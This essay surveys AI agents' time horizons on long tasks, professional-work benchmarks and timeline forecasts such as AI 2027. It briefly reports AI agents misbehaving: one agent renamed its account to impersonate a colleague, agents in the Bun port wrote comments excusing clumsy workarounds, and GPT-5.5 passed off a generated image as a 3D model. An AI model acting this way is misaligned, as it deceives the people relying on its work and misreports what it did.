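Checks have to come early to be useful. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the agents' records contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. In one run, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

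A manager could catch many such errors by reading the agents' work at each stage, but would miss some. Returning an agent to the point just before its error would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Splitting a project doesn't help if the person checking each part compares it with the same bad plan. Most of these runs were short attempts to answer questions, so the proportions may differ for month-long projects.

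Weighting by hours seems the best choice for forecasting how much labour AI can replace, with divisible projects entered as separate parts plus the time needed to plan and check them. The result also depends fairly little on the formula. In the team's case, without any splitting, the AI completes 46% of the hours under a constant failure rate and 50% under METR's curve. For a forecast of when AI can replace a person completely, the longest indivisible project in the job should get most of the weight, because the employer will still need a person until AI can complete it. But the AI's chance of completing that project could be 0.1% or 12%, depending on the formula, so this forecast should have a much wider range of dates.

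## What long projects and paid professional work show

Task length alone can't explain how AI agents perform on long projects. METR's curve implies that the AI models of early 2026 should fail most month-long projects, but by then AI agents had written programs that would have taken people many months. Yet the best agent at the time completed only about 4% of a set of freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average.

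### Large programs that are easy to check

In his spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt described giving AI agents two software projects that he thought would take one person between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of their programs beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other seemed likely to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Greenblatt didn't name the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

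Based partly on this evidence, he estimated that the 50% time horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years for programming that is easy and cheap to check and needs few new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times as long. He thought the horizon on randomly chosen programming tasks inside AI companies was a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same models could therefore have horizons 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked programming as on the companies' tasks.

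Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on this work but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If those horizons are two years (4,000 working hours) and three days (24 working hours), the log-odds of success fall by only about 0.3 each time project length doubles. That is half the slope of older models on METR's tasks, so length would only weakly predict which projects succeed.

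Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat until the budget runs out. A bad decision usually does limited damage because a later test exposes it. Developers can also train the AI on tasks that are easy to check. He thinks performance drops most sharply between tasks that an AI can check itself and tasks that only its developers can check.

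The agents had poor judgement, often working on the wrong things and stopping before they tried any serious improvements. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, and later had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to keep going and get them to tidy their code. He also gave them an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. They made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress on it, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

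### Whether these count as long tasks

When an AI builds a program through thousands of small changes, each with its own test, a sceptic could say that it has done thousands of short tasks rather than one long one. The sceptic could compare the changes to separate maths problems, which METR does not count as one long task.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the parts of a program have to work together, unlike separate maths problems. Greenblatt accepts that some software is much easier to build piece by piece than other software. Programs that run on many computers at once or depend on clever algorithms are harder to build this way. His main reply is that if an AI can keep noticing and correcting its mistakes, extra length adds little difficulty, and each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the one before.

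How much testing helps an AI complete a long project depends on how many mistakes the tests catch. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and an AI gets each step right 95% of the time. Without tests, it will almost certainly fail. If it repeats every step that fails a test, and the tests miss 1% of its mistakes, it will need about 50 repeats and will have a 59% chance of finishing without an undetected mistake. If the tests miss 10%, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

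So the sceptic is right that success on these projects doesn't show that AI could run a month-long project whose parts are hard to test. But employers have a lot of work that is easy to test, and AI can take over that work whether or not we call it long.

### The port of Bun

The best-documented example is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of the AI model Claude Fable 5 to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model.

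The original program had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours in total. People are bad at estimating such projects, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate for a rewrite can become 18 months or more. But even if Sumner's figure were three times too high, the port would still be 50 times as long as the 40-hour horizon that METR measured months later.

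The task suited AI unusually well. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and the tests, which made over a million checks, worked with either language. Sumner also supervised closely:

- He decided to convert everything at once and to keep the original structure.
- He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
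- He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. When something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

Early on, the agents interfered with one another's files, so he banned the commands that caused this. Two reviewing agents examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. When the agents making the changes later wrote long comments to excuse clumsy workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject these.

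### Passing tests and being ready to use

Sumner made the new code Bun's main version once it had passed every test, after confirming that the tests were really running and trying some commands himself. He wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Bun's developers later found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages but had code inside a certain kind of internal check. Zig runs that code, whereas Rust leaves it out of the finished program along with the check.

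Nineteen faults are few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 old ones. Anthropic's coding tool began using it in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. In this case, code that passed the tests was fit to merge but needed more work before release.

Most projects have much weaker tests, so code that passes them is probably further from being usable. Tests also don't measure whether people can easily understand and change the code. Greenblatt's agents wrote low-quality code even though he had told them to clean it up regularly. Bun mostly avoided this problem because the agents copied the structure of a program that people had designed.

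### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks to see whether METR's findings on software applied elsewhere. Its data are from 2025, so the levels are out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative. For software, science questions and maths contests, the best models had 50% horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were far shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly; its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

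These estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed the same slope as on its own software tasks. None of the benchmarks tested management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

AI can catch up in a field where it started behind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model scored 78.7% on a revised version of OSWorld, the computer-use test on which students had scored 72%.

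METR found that a time horizon made little sense for some work, such as answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. On another benchmark, METR counted only the parts of each video needed to answer the question, and still found little or no relationship between length and success. It suspects that questions about long videos don't require many more steps than questions about short ones.

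### Office work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. A typical task is to produce a document or spreadsheet, which takes an expert about seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation then compares the AI's version with the human one without being told which is which, although the AI's style sometimes gives it away.

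When OpenAI launched the benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI. The human versions came from experienced people, so the benchmark sets a higher standard than the work of an ordinary competent professional. But experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so individual verdicts are unreliable.

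AI models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. This was mainly because it struggled to work out what it hadn't been told.

A high win rate doesn't save as much time as one might expect, because somebody still has to check the work. Patwardhan and her colleagues considered an expert who reviews the AI's attempt and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. Her speed-up is

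$$\frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$$

where $H$ is the time she would need without AI, $M$ is the AI's time, $R$ is the time to review its work and $w$ is the win rate. The averages were 404 minutes for $H$ and 109 for $R$, while GPT-5 took under five minutes. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, she would be 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's win rate and the same times, she would be about 2.3 times as fast. Even an AI that always won would make her only 3.6 times as fast unless she could check its work more quickly.

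### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork who had already done the work. Examples include an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half took 11.5 hours or less. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

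The best AI completed 2.5% of the projects at launch in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the rise is probably due to better conditions, since the newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. If the log-odds of success kept rising at the same rate, AI would complete half of the projects by early 2027, but two measurements under different conditions are a poor basis for a forecast.

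An analysis of early failures in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete work in 35.7%, file problems in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Long projects offer more chances to leave something out or contradict earlier work. But the most common problem was amateurish-looking work, which can also make a short project fail.

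AI is also bad at checking this kind of work. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it to match their verdicts on older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. To catch the fake picture, it would have had to open and inspect the 3D model, and AI agents are still unreliable at operating the software this requires. Claude improved its work on Bun by testing it repeatedly, but an AI can't do that if it can't see what is wrong with its work.

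### Why AI fails at longer work

GPT-5.5's results on different benchmarks help separate the effect of task length from other causes. Expert-SWE is OpenAI's internal set of long programming tasks, which take human experts about 20 hours on average, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. The predictions below start from the GDPval result and assume that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time average task length doubles, as they did for older models on METR's tasks.

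| Benchmark | Main kind of work | Average human time | Predicted from length | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | research and writing | 7 hours | (starting point) | 85% |
| Expert-SWE | programming | 20 hours | 69% | 73% |
| Remote Labor Index | design, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | 62% | 6% |

Task length predicts the programming result fairly well, but its prediction for the freelance projects is off by a factor of ten. The benchmarks define success differently, so the comparison is loose, but a gap this large must have other causes too.

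Success within the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. AI still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. GPT-5.5 completed only about 15 of the 240 projects, so this pattern is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the comparison between benchmarks.

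APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, also has relatively short tasks that AI often fails. The tasks take people about two hours, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). In February 2026, the best score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. GDPval gives the AI only the files it needs, while in APEX-Agents it has to find them among irrelevant ones. The creators of APEX-Agents also used AI to help make its tasks harder, which may explain some of the difference.

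High standards for finished work add to the difficulty. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional tasks with checkable results, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4% but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. An employer would have to find what was missing from the other tasks and finish it.

Length therefore seems to matter mostly because longer tasks usually contain more decisions that nobody can check immediately, and more often depend on information that isn't in the instructions. Where neither is true, as with Bun, AI can complete projects that would take people years. Length remains useful for comparing tasks of the same kind, as METR's software tasks and GDPval both show. But a forecaster shouldn't apply a horizon measured on software to other work without asking how easily the AI could check its results. For example, an engineer who moves customer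 records to a new database can write a test to confirm that every record arrived, but she can't write one to determine which of two conflicting addresses is correct if only her colleagues know.

### From realistic tasks to whole jobs

Even the most realistic benchmark may be a poor guide to when AI will take over a job. The Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate his own work argues that developers need benchmarks they can run quickly and often, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end. His three tasks in February 2026 were less tidy, and his forecasts for them didn't follow their length. Epoch AI gives the dates by which he thought AI would have an even chance of success:

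| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model (several days for a person) | working site with wrong predictions and missing features | late 2027 |
| Copy an article to two websites (about two hours) | most of the text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | mid-2028 |
| Write an article about supplied data | readable, but with so many errors that he would rather start again | late 2028 or early 2029 |

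He expected AI to be able to rebuild the website before it could write the article, although the article takes a person far less time and he found it easier. He thought this because companies can't easily measure good writing and have more to gain from improving AI at coding.

Brand and Burnham make a related argument about GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. All three give the AI a single set of instructions, with no chance to ask the client questions or revise the work after feedback. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but think that even near-perfect scores would mostly shift professionals' time from carrying out tasks to planning, delegating and checking.

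This argument is convincing about high scores but applies much less to low ones. An AI that wins most GDPval comparisons may still be unable to do an accountant's job, because the benchmark leaves out so much of it. But if an AI fails most Remote Labor Index projects, even with a complete brief and all the necessary files, it is very unlikely to replace the freelancers who did them. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is therefore good evidence that AI couldn't yet do most of this work in mid-2026, whereas a score of 90% would leave open how much of a freelancer's job AI could do.

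## What task length forecasting models treat as matching professionals

Realistic benchmarks don't show how much better AI would have to get before it could take over a whole job, so forecasters who build a mathematical model have to choose a number for this. Several of the best-known forecasts express it as a required time horizon, with values ranging from six weeks to 125 years.

### How *AI 2027* turned a time horizon into a date

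In April 2025 the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company in early 2027 and surpasses people at every mental task about a year later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the early 2027 date.

They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget. Their simpler method needs only a few inputs:

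| Input (median estimate) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Required 80% horizon on METR's tasks | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 45% | 40% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

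The horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought that an AI able to do real work that takes the best engineers six months could probably automate large coding projects. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because real work provides less feedback than METR's tasks do, and because METR's contractors are slower than the best engineers. He was very unsure, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

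Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks long before it could do year-long ones. An AI with a month-long horizon might automate much of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

Lifland also chose the 80% success rate by judgement. An AI exactly as good as METR's testers would succeed less than half the time if it had to match the average time of the testers who finished. But AI's abilities were much more uneven than people's, so Lifland thought the models of 2025 might have needed a success rate above 90%. He expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven and settled on 80%, partly because METR already published horizons at that success rate.

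Going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the last would finish in spring 2031. With Lifland's median inputs and no inherent shortening of the doubling time, the model gave September 2028. Most of the difference came from its assumption that AI would speed up AI research along the way.

Lifland put more weight on a second method, in which task length is only one of several gaps AI still has to close. It starts from the date when AI should match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. It then adds the months each remaining gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

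| Gap between the benchmark and real work | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Task length makes up 42% of Lifland's total but only 17% of FutureSearch's. FutureSearch's largest gap was working without ready-made tests. That judgment looks right, because AI has since ported Bun but still fails most freelance design projects. The method gave a median of December 2028 with Lifland's estimates and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

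### Milestones in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods that December. It makes the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of directly on the date. The forecaster estimates how the horizon rises with effective compute, finds the amount needed to reach the required length, and forecasts when a leading company will have that much. The last step allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and for help from AI.

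| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | replace all of an AI company's human coders, using 5% of its computing |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | also match the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, so that AI research no longer needs people |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | at least match top experts at virtually all mental tasks, and be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

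The model requires a particular task length only for its first milestone, the Automated Coder, but AI does not match professionals in general until the third. Its dates for the later milestones depend on how quickly AI gets better at directing research, and AI Futures Project converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore gives little direct information about when AI will match the best lawyers.

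With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder, while the old one had given January 2027 under the assumption that doubling times shrink. About two years of this nearly five-year difference came from correcting how the model handled AI's effect on research. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress stayed twice as fast indefinitely, even though improvements get harder to find. The old model also had a programming error that exaggerated the speed-up.

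Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Lifland use different inputs. They revised them in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| Required 80% horizon | 1 year | 125 years |
| Median date for the Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

By August they had lost some confidence in this approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives coding uplift the most weight and adds AI companies' revenue as a third guide, partly because its authors aren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

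### Constant and shrinking doubling times

With exponential growth and a doubling time of $D$, $n$ doublings take $nD$. In the superexponential version, the first doubling takes $D$ and each later one takes a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$T_n = D\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

When $q$ is below 1, this total never exceeds $D/(1-q)$, however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and $q = 0.9$, the limit is 36 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

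The dates below start from an 80% horizon of eight hours in late November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week implies roughly this figure if its success rate falls with task length as it did for older models. The first doubling takes 3.6 months in both columns.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, 2025) | 4.9 | May 2028 | February 2028 |
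| 1 year (Kokotajlo, 2026) | 8.0 | April 2029 | August 2028 |
| 10 years (Lifland, 2025) | 11.3 | April 2030 | December 2028 |
| 125 years (Lifland, 2026) | 14.9 | May 2031 | April 2029 |
| Infinite | – | never | November 2029 |

Raising the required task length from 1.5 months to 125 years delays the forecast date by three years if the doubling time is constant, but by 14 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A forecaster who is sure that doublings are getting shorter can therefore worry much less about the required length, but has to know how fast they are shrinking. If each doubling took 5% less time instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite in late 2032 instead of 2029.

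Nobody has measured this rate well. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing it alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he set the rate mainly by judging how much harder various jumps in task length would be, without looking at the dates that resulted. He puts the chance that growth is superexponential at about 90%. He accepts that somebody with different intuitions could get a much later date, and thinks this is unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend to extend.

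Kwa's alternative model doesn't use a time horizon. Instead, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. The model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. This suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on an infinite horizon. But Kwa's model also relies on an uncertain input, because its starting point, that AI could already do 25–50% of the work in January 2026, is an educated guess.

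### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

The main argument for superexponential growth assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Once it does, no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%, so its time horizon is infinite. A quantity with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite, so the doubling time must shrink at some point, unless the horizon suddenly jumps.

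AI Futures Project illustrates this with two lines. Suppose an AI starts a task six points ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person gains three points an hour and the AI only two. The person catches up after six hours, so the AI is the better choice for shorter tasks. In general the person catches up after

$$t^* = \frac{a_0 - h_0}{h - a}$$

where $a_0$ and $h_0$ are the starting scores of the AI and the person, and $a$ and $h$ are their hourly gains. If the AI improves to 2.5 points an hour, the person needs 12 hours to catch up. At 2.9 points the person needs 60 hours, and at three points the person never catches up. A modest final improvement therefore takes the horizon from 60 hours to infinity. However, if each advance only halved the remaining difference between the hourly gains, the horizon would double each time and never become infinite. The illustration shows how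 the horizon could become infinite at a finite date but doesn't prove that it will.

Lifland adds that as tasks get longer, extending them further may require fewer new skills. An AI must learn many separate things to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but one that can complete a 100-year project can already plan, notice mistakes and change course, so it probably needs to learn little more to complete a 500-year one.

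A physicist who read AI Futures Project's post replied that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer might work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time on engineering, or ten years in total, so the physicist argued that an AI that completed 80% of ten-year tasks would surpass any individual engineer. Its horizon could then keep growing exponentially to 100 and then 1,000 years without becoming infinite, just as chess programs' ratings have kept rising but remained finite since the programs passed the best human. AI Futures Project still preferred superexponential growth but considered the physicist's view reasonable, and its model lets users assume both that each doubling of the horizon is equally difficult and that a shorter horizon is sufficient.

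The physicist seems right about the required length. The infinite-horizon argument concerns what happens eventually, but forecasters need to know about the range from week-long tasks to tasks of a year or ten years. In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic themselves doubted how relevant the argument was to the range they were forecasting. They also noted that METR grades AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it outperforms people. If success rates fall for both people and AI on very long tasks, an AI could outperform people at every length and still have a finite horizon. Lifland now prefers to assume that a person always finishes eventually, which avoids this problem but isn't how METR measures.

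The available data don't settle the matter. Progress sped up in 2024, but Kokotajlo leaned against treating this as the start of a rise to infinity. Benchmarks that nobody expects to grow superexponentially sped up too. Companies had also just greatly increased reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and couldn't keep increasing it at that pace. In December 2025, his forecast for the Automated Coder was 2034 if each doubling of task length was equally difficult, or 2030 if he also used the faster recent doubling time.

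Lifland makes one prediction that METR could check, which is that AI's success rate should fall more gently with task length as AI gets better at long tasks. In the interview, he thought this might not be happening yet. Claude Opus 4.6's flatter curve is poor evidence for his theory, because it came largely from failures on very easy tasks.

### Kokotajlo's one year and Lifland's 125

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's required horizons differ by seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. The effect is smaller in the AI Futures Model because its doublings get easier, so later ones take less time. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated that replacing Kokotajlo's one year with 125 years delayed the forecast for the Automated Coder by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029.

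Lifland thinks they disagree partly because Kokotajlo would accept a lower success rate. Both state their requirement as an 80% horizon, so a forecaster who would accept a lower rate has to enter a shorter horizon. With the slope typical of older models, an AI that succeeds on 80% of one-year tasks should succeed on about half of five-year tasks. A forecaster who considers 50% success on five-year tasks enough would therefore enter one year. This fivefold difference would explain 2.3 of the seven doublings.

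Forecasts also differ in how they count work that many people do at the same time. Suppose 50 engineers spend a year building the software that trains a company's models. One person working alone would need at least 50 years, so the project could count as a 50-year task. But if the engineers mostly worked on separate parts and met once a week to agree on how the parts fit together, it could count as 50 one-year tasks plus some coordination. The shorter length fits better with METR's rule against counting easily divided work as one long task. The 50-year length makes more sense if every engineer's decisions kept changing what the others had to do.

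Kokotajlo also argues that AI doesn't have to be able to do the longest tasks from the start. It may be enough for AI to speed up its own development so much that its horizon always exceeds the length of the next task before the company needs that task done. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument. It may be correct, but it makes the required horizon depend on how much AI speeds up research, which is one of the things the model is meant to estimate.

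Neither figure comes from a measurement. Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one in spring 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. One reader objected that the milestone is vague, since no company has to choose between firing its engineers and giving up AI. People could therefore disagree about whether it had been reached. The blog's reply acknowledged this and said the alternatives seemed worse. Another reader suggested that the requirement should be shorter because METR runs models with fairly basic software, while a company could build tools that split long projects into parts and check each one. Lifland thought this concern was valid but probably minor.

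### Converting METR's horizons to company work

A required horizon also depends on whose tasks it covers. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt multiplied METR's 50% horizons by 0.5 to estimate the horizon on randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company. He measured task length as the time the company's own engineers would need if they had the right skills but no special knowledge of the task.

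He expected AI to do worse on company tasks because they are messier and harder to check than METR's. But companies can train AI on their own code and focus on the tasks that matter most to them, which could narrow the gap. He called the factor a guess and said it was unclear how it would change.

Halving the horizon sets a forecast back by only one doubling, or 3.6 months at the latest rate. Lifland's 2025 estimate implied a much larger correction. He equated six months of real work with ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 0.05. Recent evidence is closer to Lifland's figure. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably between two and three hours. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, which gives a factor of around 0.06. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's tasks were research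 rather than engineering alone, but it suggests a factor of 0.5 is now too high. Greenblatt had lowered his own estimate to between a third and a half by spring 2026.

### Research taste

After the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Model covers research taste, the ability to choose a research direction, pick good experiments and learn from the results. Coding speed alone has limited value because a company can run only as many experiments as its chips allow. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so in the model an AI with five times the taste gets five times as much research value from the same chips.

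The model places researchers on a scale of standard deviations from the median researcher at an AI company. The best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 SDs above the median, and the August update puts the value of that person's experiments at about four times the median researcher's. If each SD multiplies taste by the same factor, a researcher $s$ SDs above the median has taste

$$T(s) = 4^{s/3.1}$$

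Each SD is then worth a factor of about 1.56.

The evidence for this scale is thin. AI Futures Project surveyed 12 people, whose median answers implied that one SD near the top of the range was worth about as much as one SD across the whole upper half. This supports the formula within the human range, but Lifland warned against relying heavily on such a small survey.

The model also uses the scale far beyond that range. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. That puts the AI about 9.3 SDs above the median, where the formula gives it 64 times the median researcher's taste. Only about one person in 100 billion billion would be that good, so nobody can check whether such a researcher would choose experiments 64 times as valuable. The model allows for an upper limit to taste, but its position is another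 guess. Taste may also be less general than the scale implies, because researchers acquire much of it from past experiments, and some of what they learned stops being useful as the field moves on.

The speed at which AI moves through the range of professional ability matters even more. AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI had crossed the human range in other fields, so the estimate is subject to all the uncertainty about which starting and finishing points to use. Kokotajlo's estimate is about 30% higher than Lifland's current one. When Lifland put his earlier, lower estimate into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

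Newer evidence suggests faster progress. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which is developing a test of research taste, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on the test's tasks. Lifland raised his estimate because of this work. But the testers can verify the answers to these tasks, and much of a good researcher's judgement concerns questions that nobody can settle for months.

### Forecasts that expect a longer wait

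The FutureSearch forecasters expected a superhuman coder in 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. They thought developers might need artificial training data for very large codebases and could struggle to produce it. They also thought AI would need to remember and balance the changing wishes of dozens of people in an organisation. A time horizon measured on self-contained tasks would not reflect either difficulty.

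Greenblatt expected delays even after AI could do most engineering. The last few skills may be the hardest to teach, and making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since research also needs experiments and good ideas. He thought it might take one to four years to go from automating engineering to building AI that could do almost any remote job.

Academic researchers have given much later dates. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey whose median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These events are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents hadn't thought the question through. The survey is also too old to reflect what AI agents can do now.

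Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a more specific reason to expect a delay. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and the computing used for AI research both grew at steady rates. If computing drives the improvement in algorithms as well as the size of models, the two growth rates should stay in proportion:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past computing growth}} \times \text{future computing growth}$$

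Halving the growth rate of computing would therefore double the horizon's doubling time. OpenAI projected that the growth of its computing would slow from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month 50% horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

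Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but differ in training computation. Horizons rose with computation roughly as the theory requires, though they levelled off slightly at the highest levels of computation. The theory assumes that extra labour, human or AI, doesn't speed up the search for better algorithms. If AI researchers can find improvements without more chips, the delay could be much shorter.

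The dates already look too late, because they assumed the horizon would double every seven months and it has been doubling about twice as fast. At the recent rate, AI would reach a one-month 50% horizon in 2027, before the projected slowdown. But the slowdown could still delay an AI that has to meet Kokotajlo's or Lifland's requirement. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would reach one year in 2029 and 125 years in 2031, but the doublings after 2028 would take longer if the growth of computing slowed.

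## What happens to later forecasts when early progress falls short

A forecast that puts automated AI research several years away usually includes predictions for the next year too. When one of those early predictions fails, the forecaster has to decide whether to change the later dates, and by how much. AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt and others faced this decision in late 2025, when AI progress seemed to be falling behind the fastest forecasts. A few months later, it began to beat many of the slower ones.

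### Three ways to revise the dates

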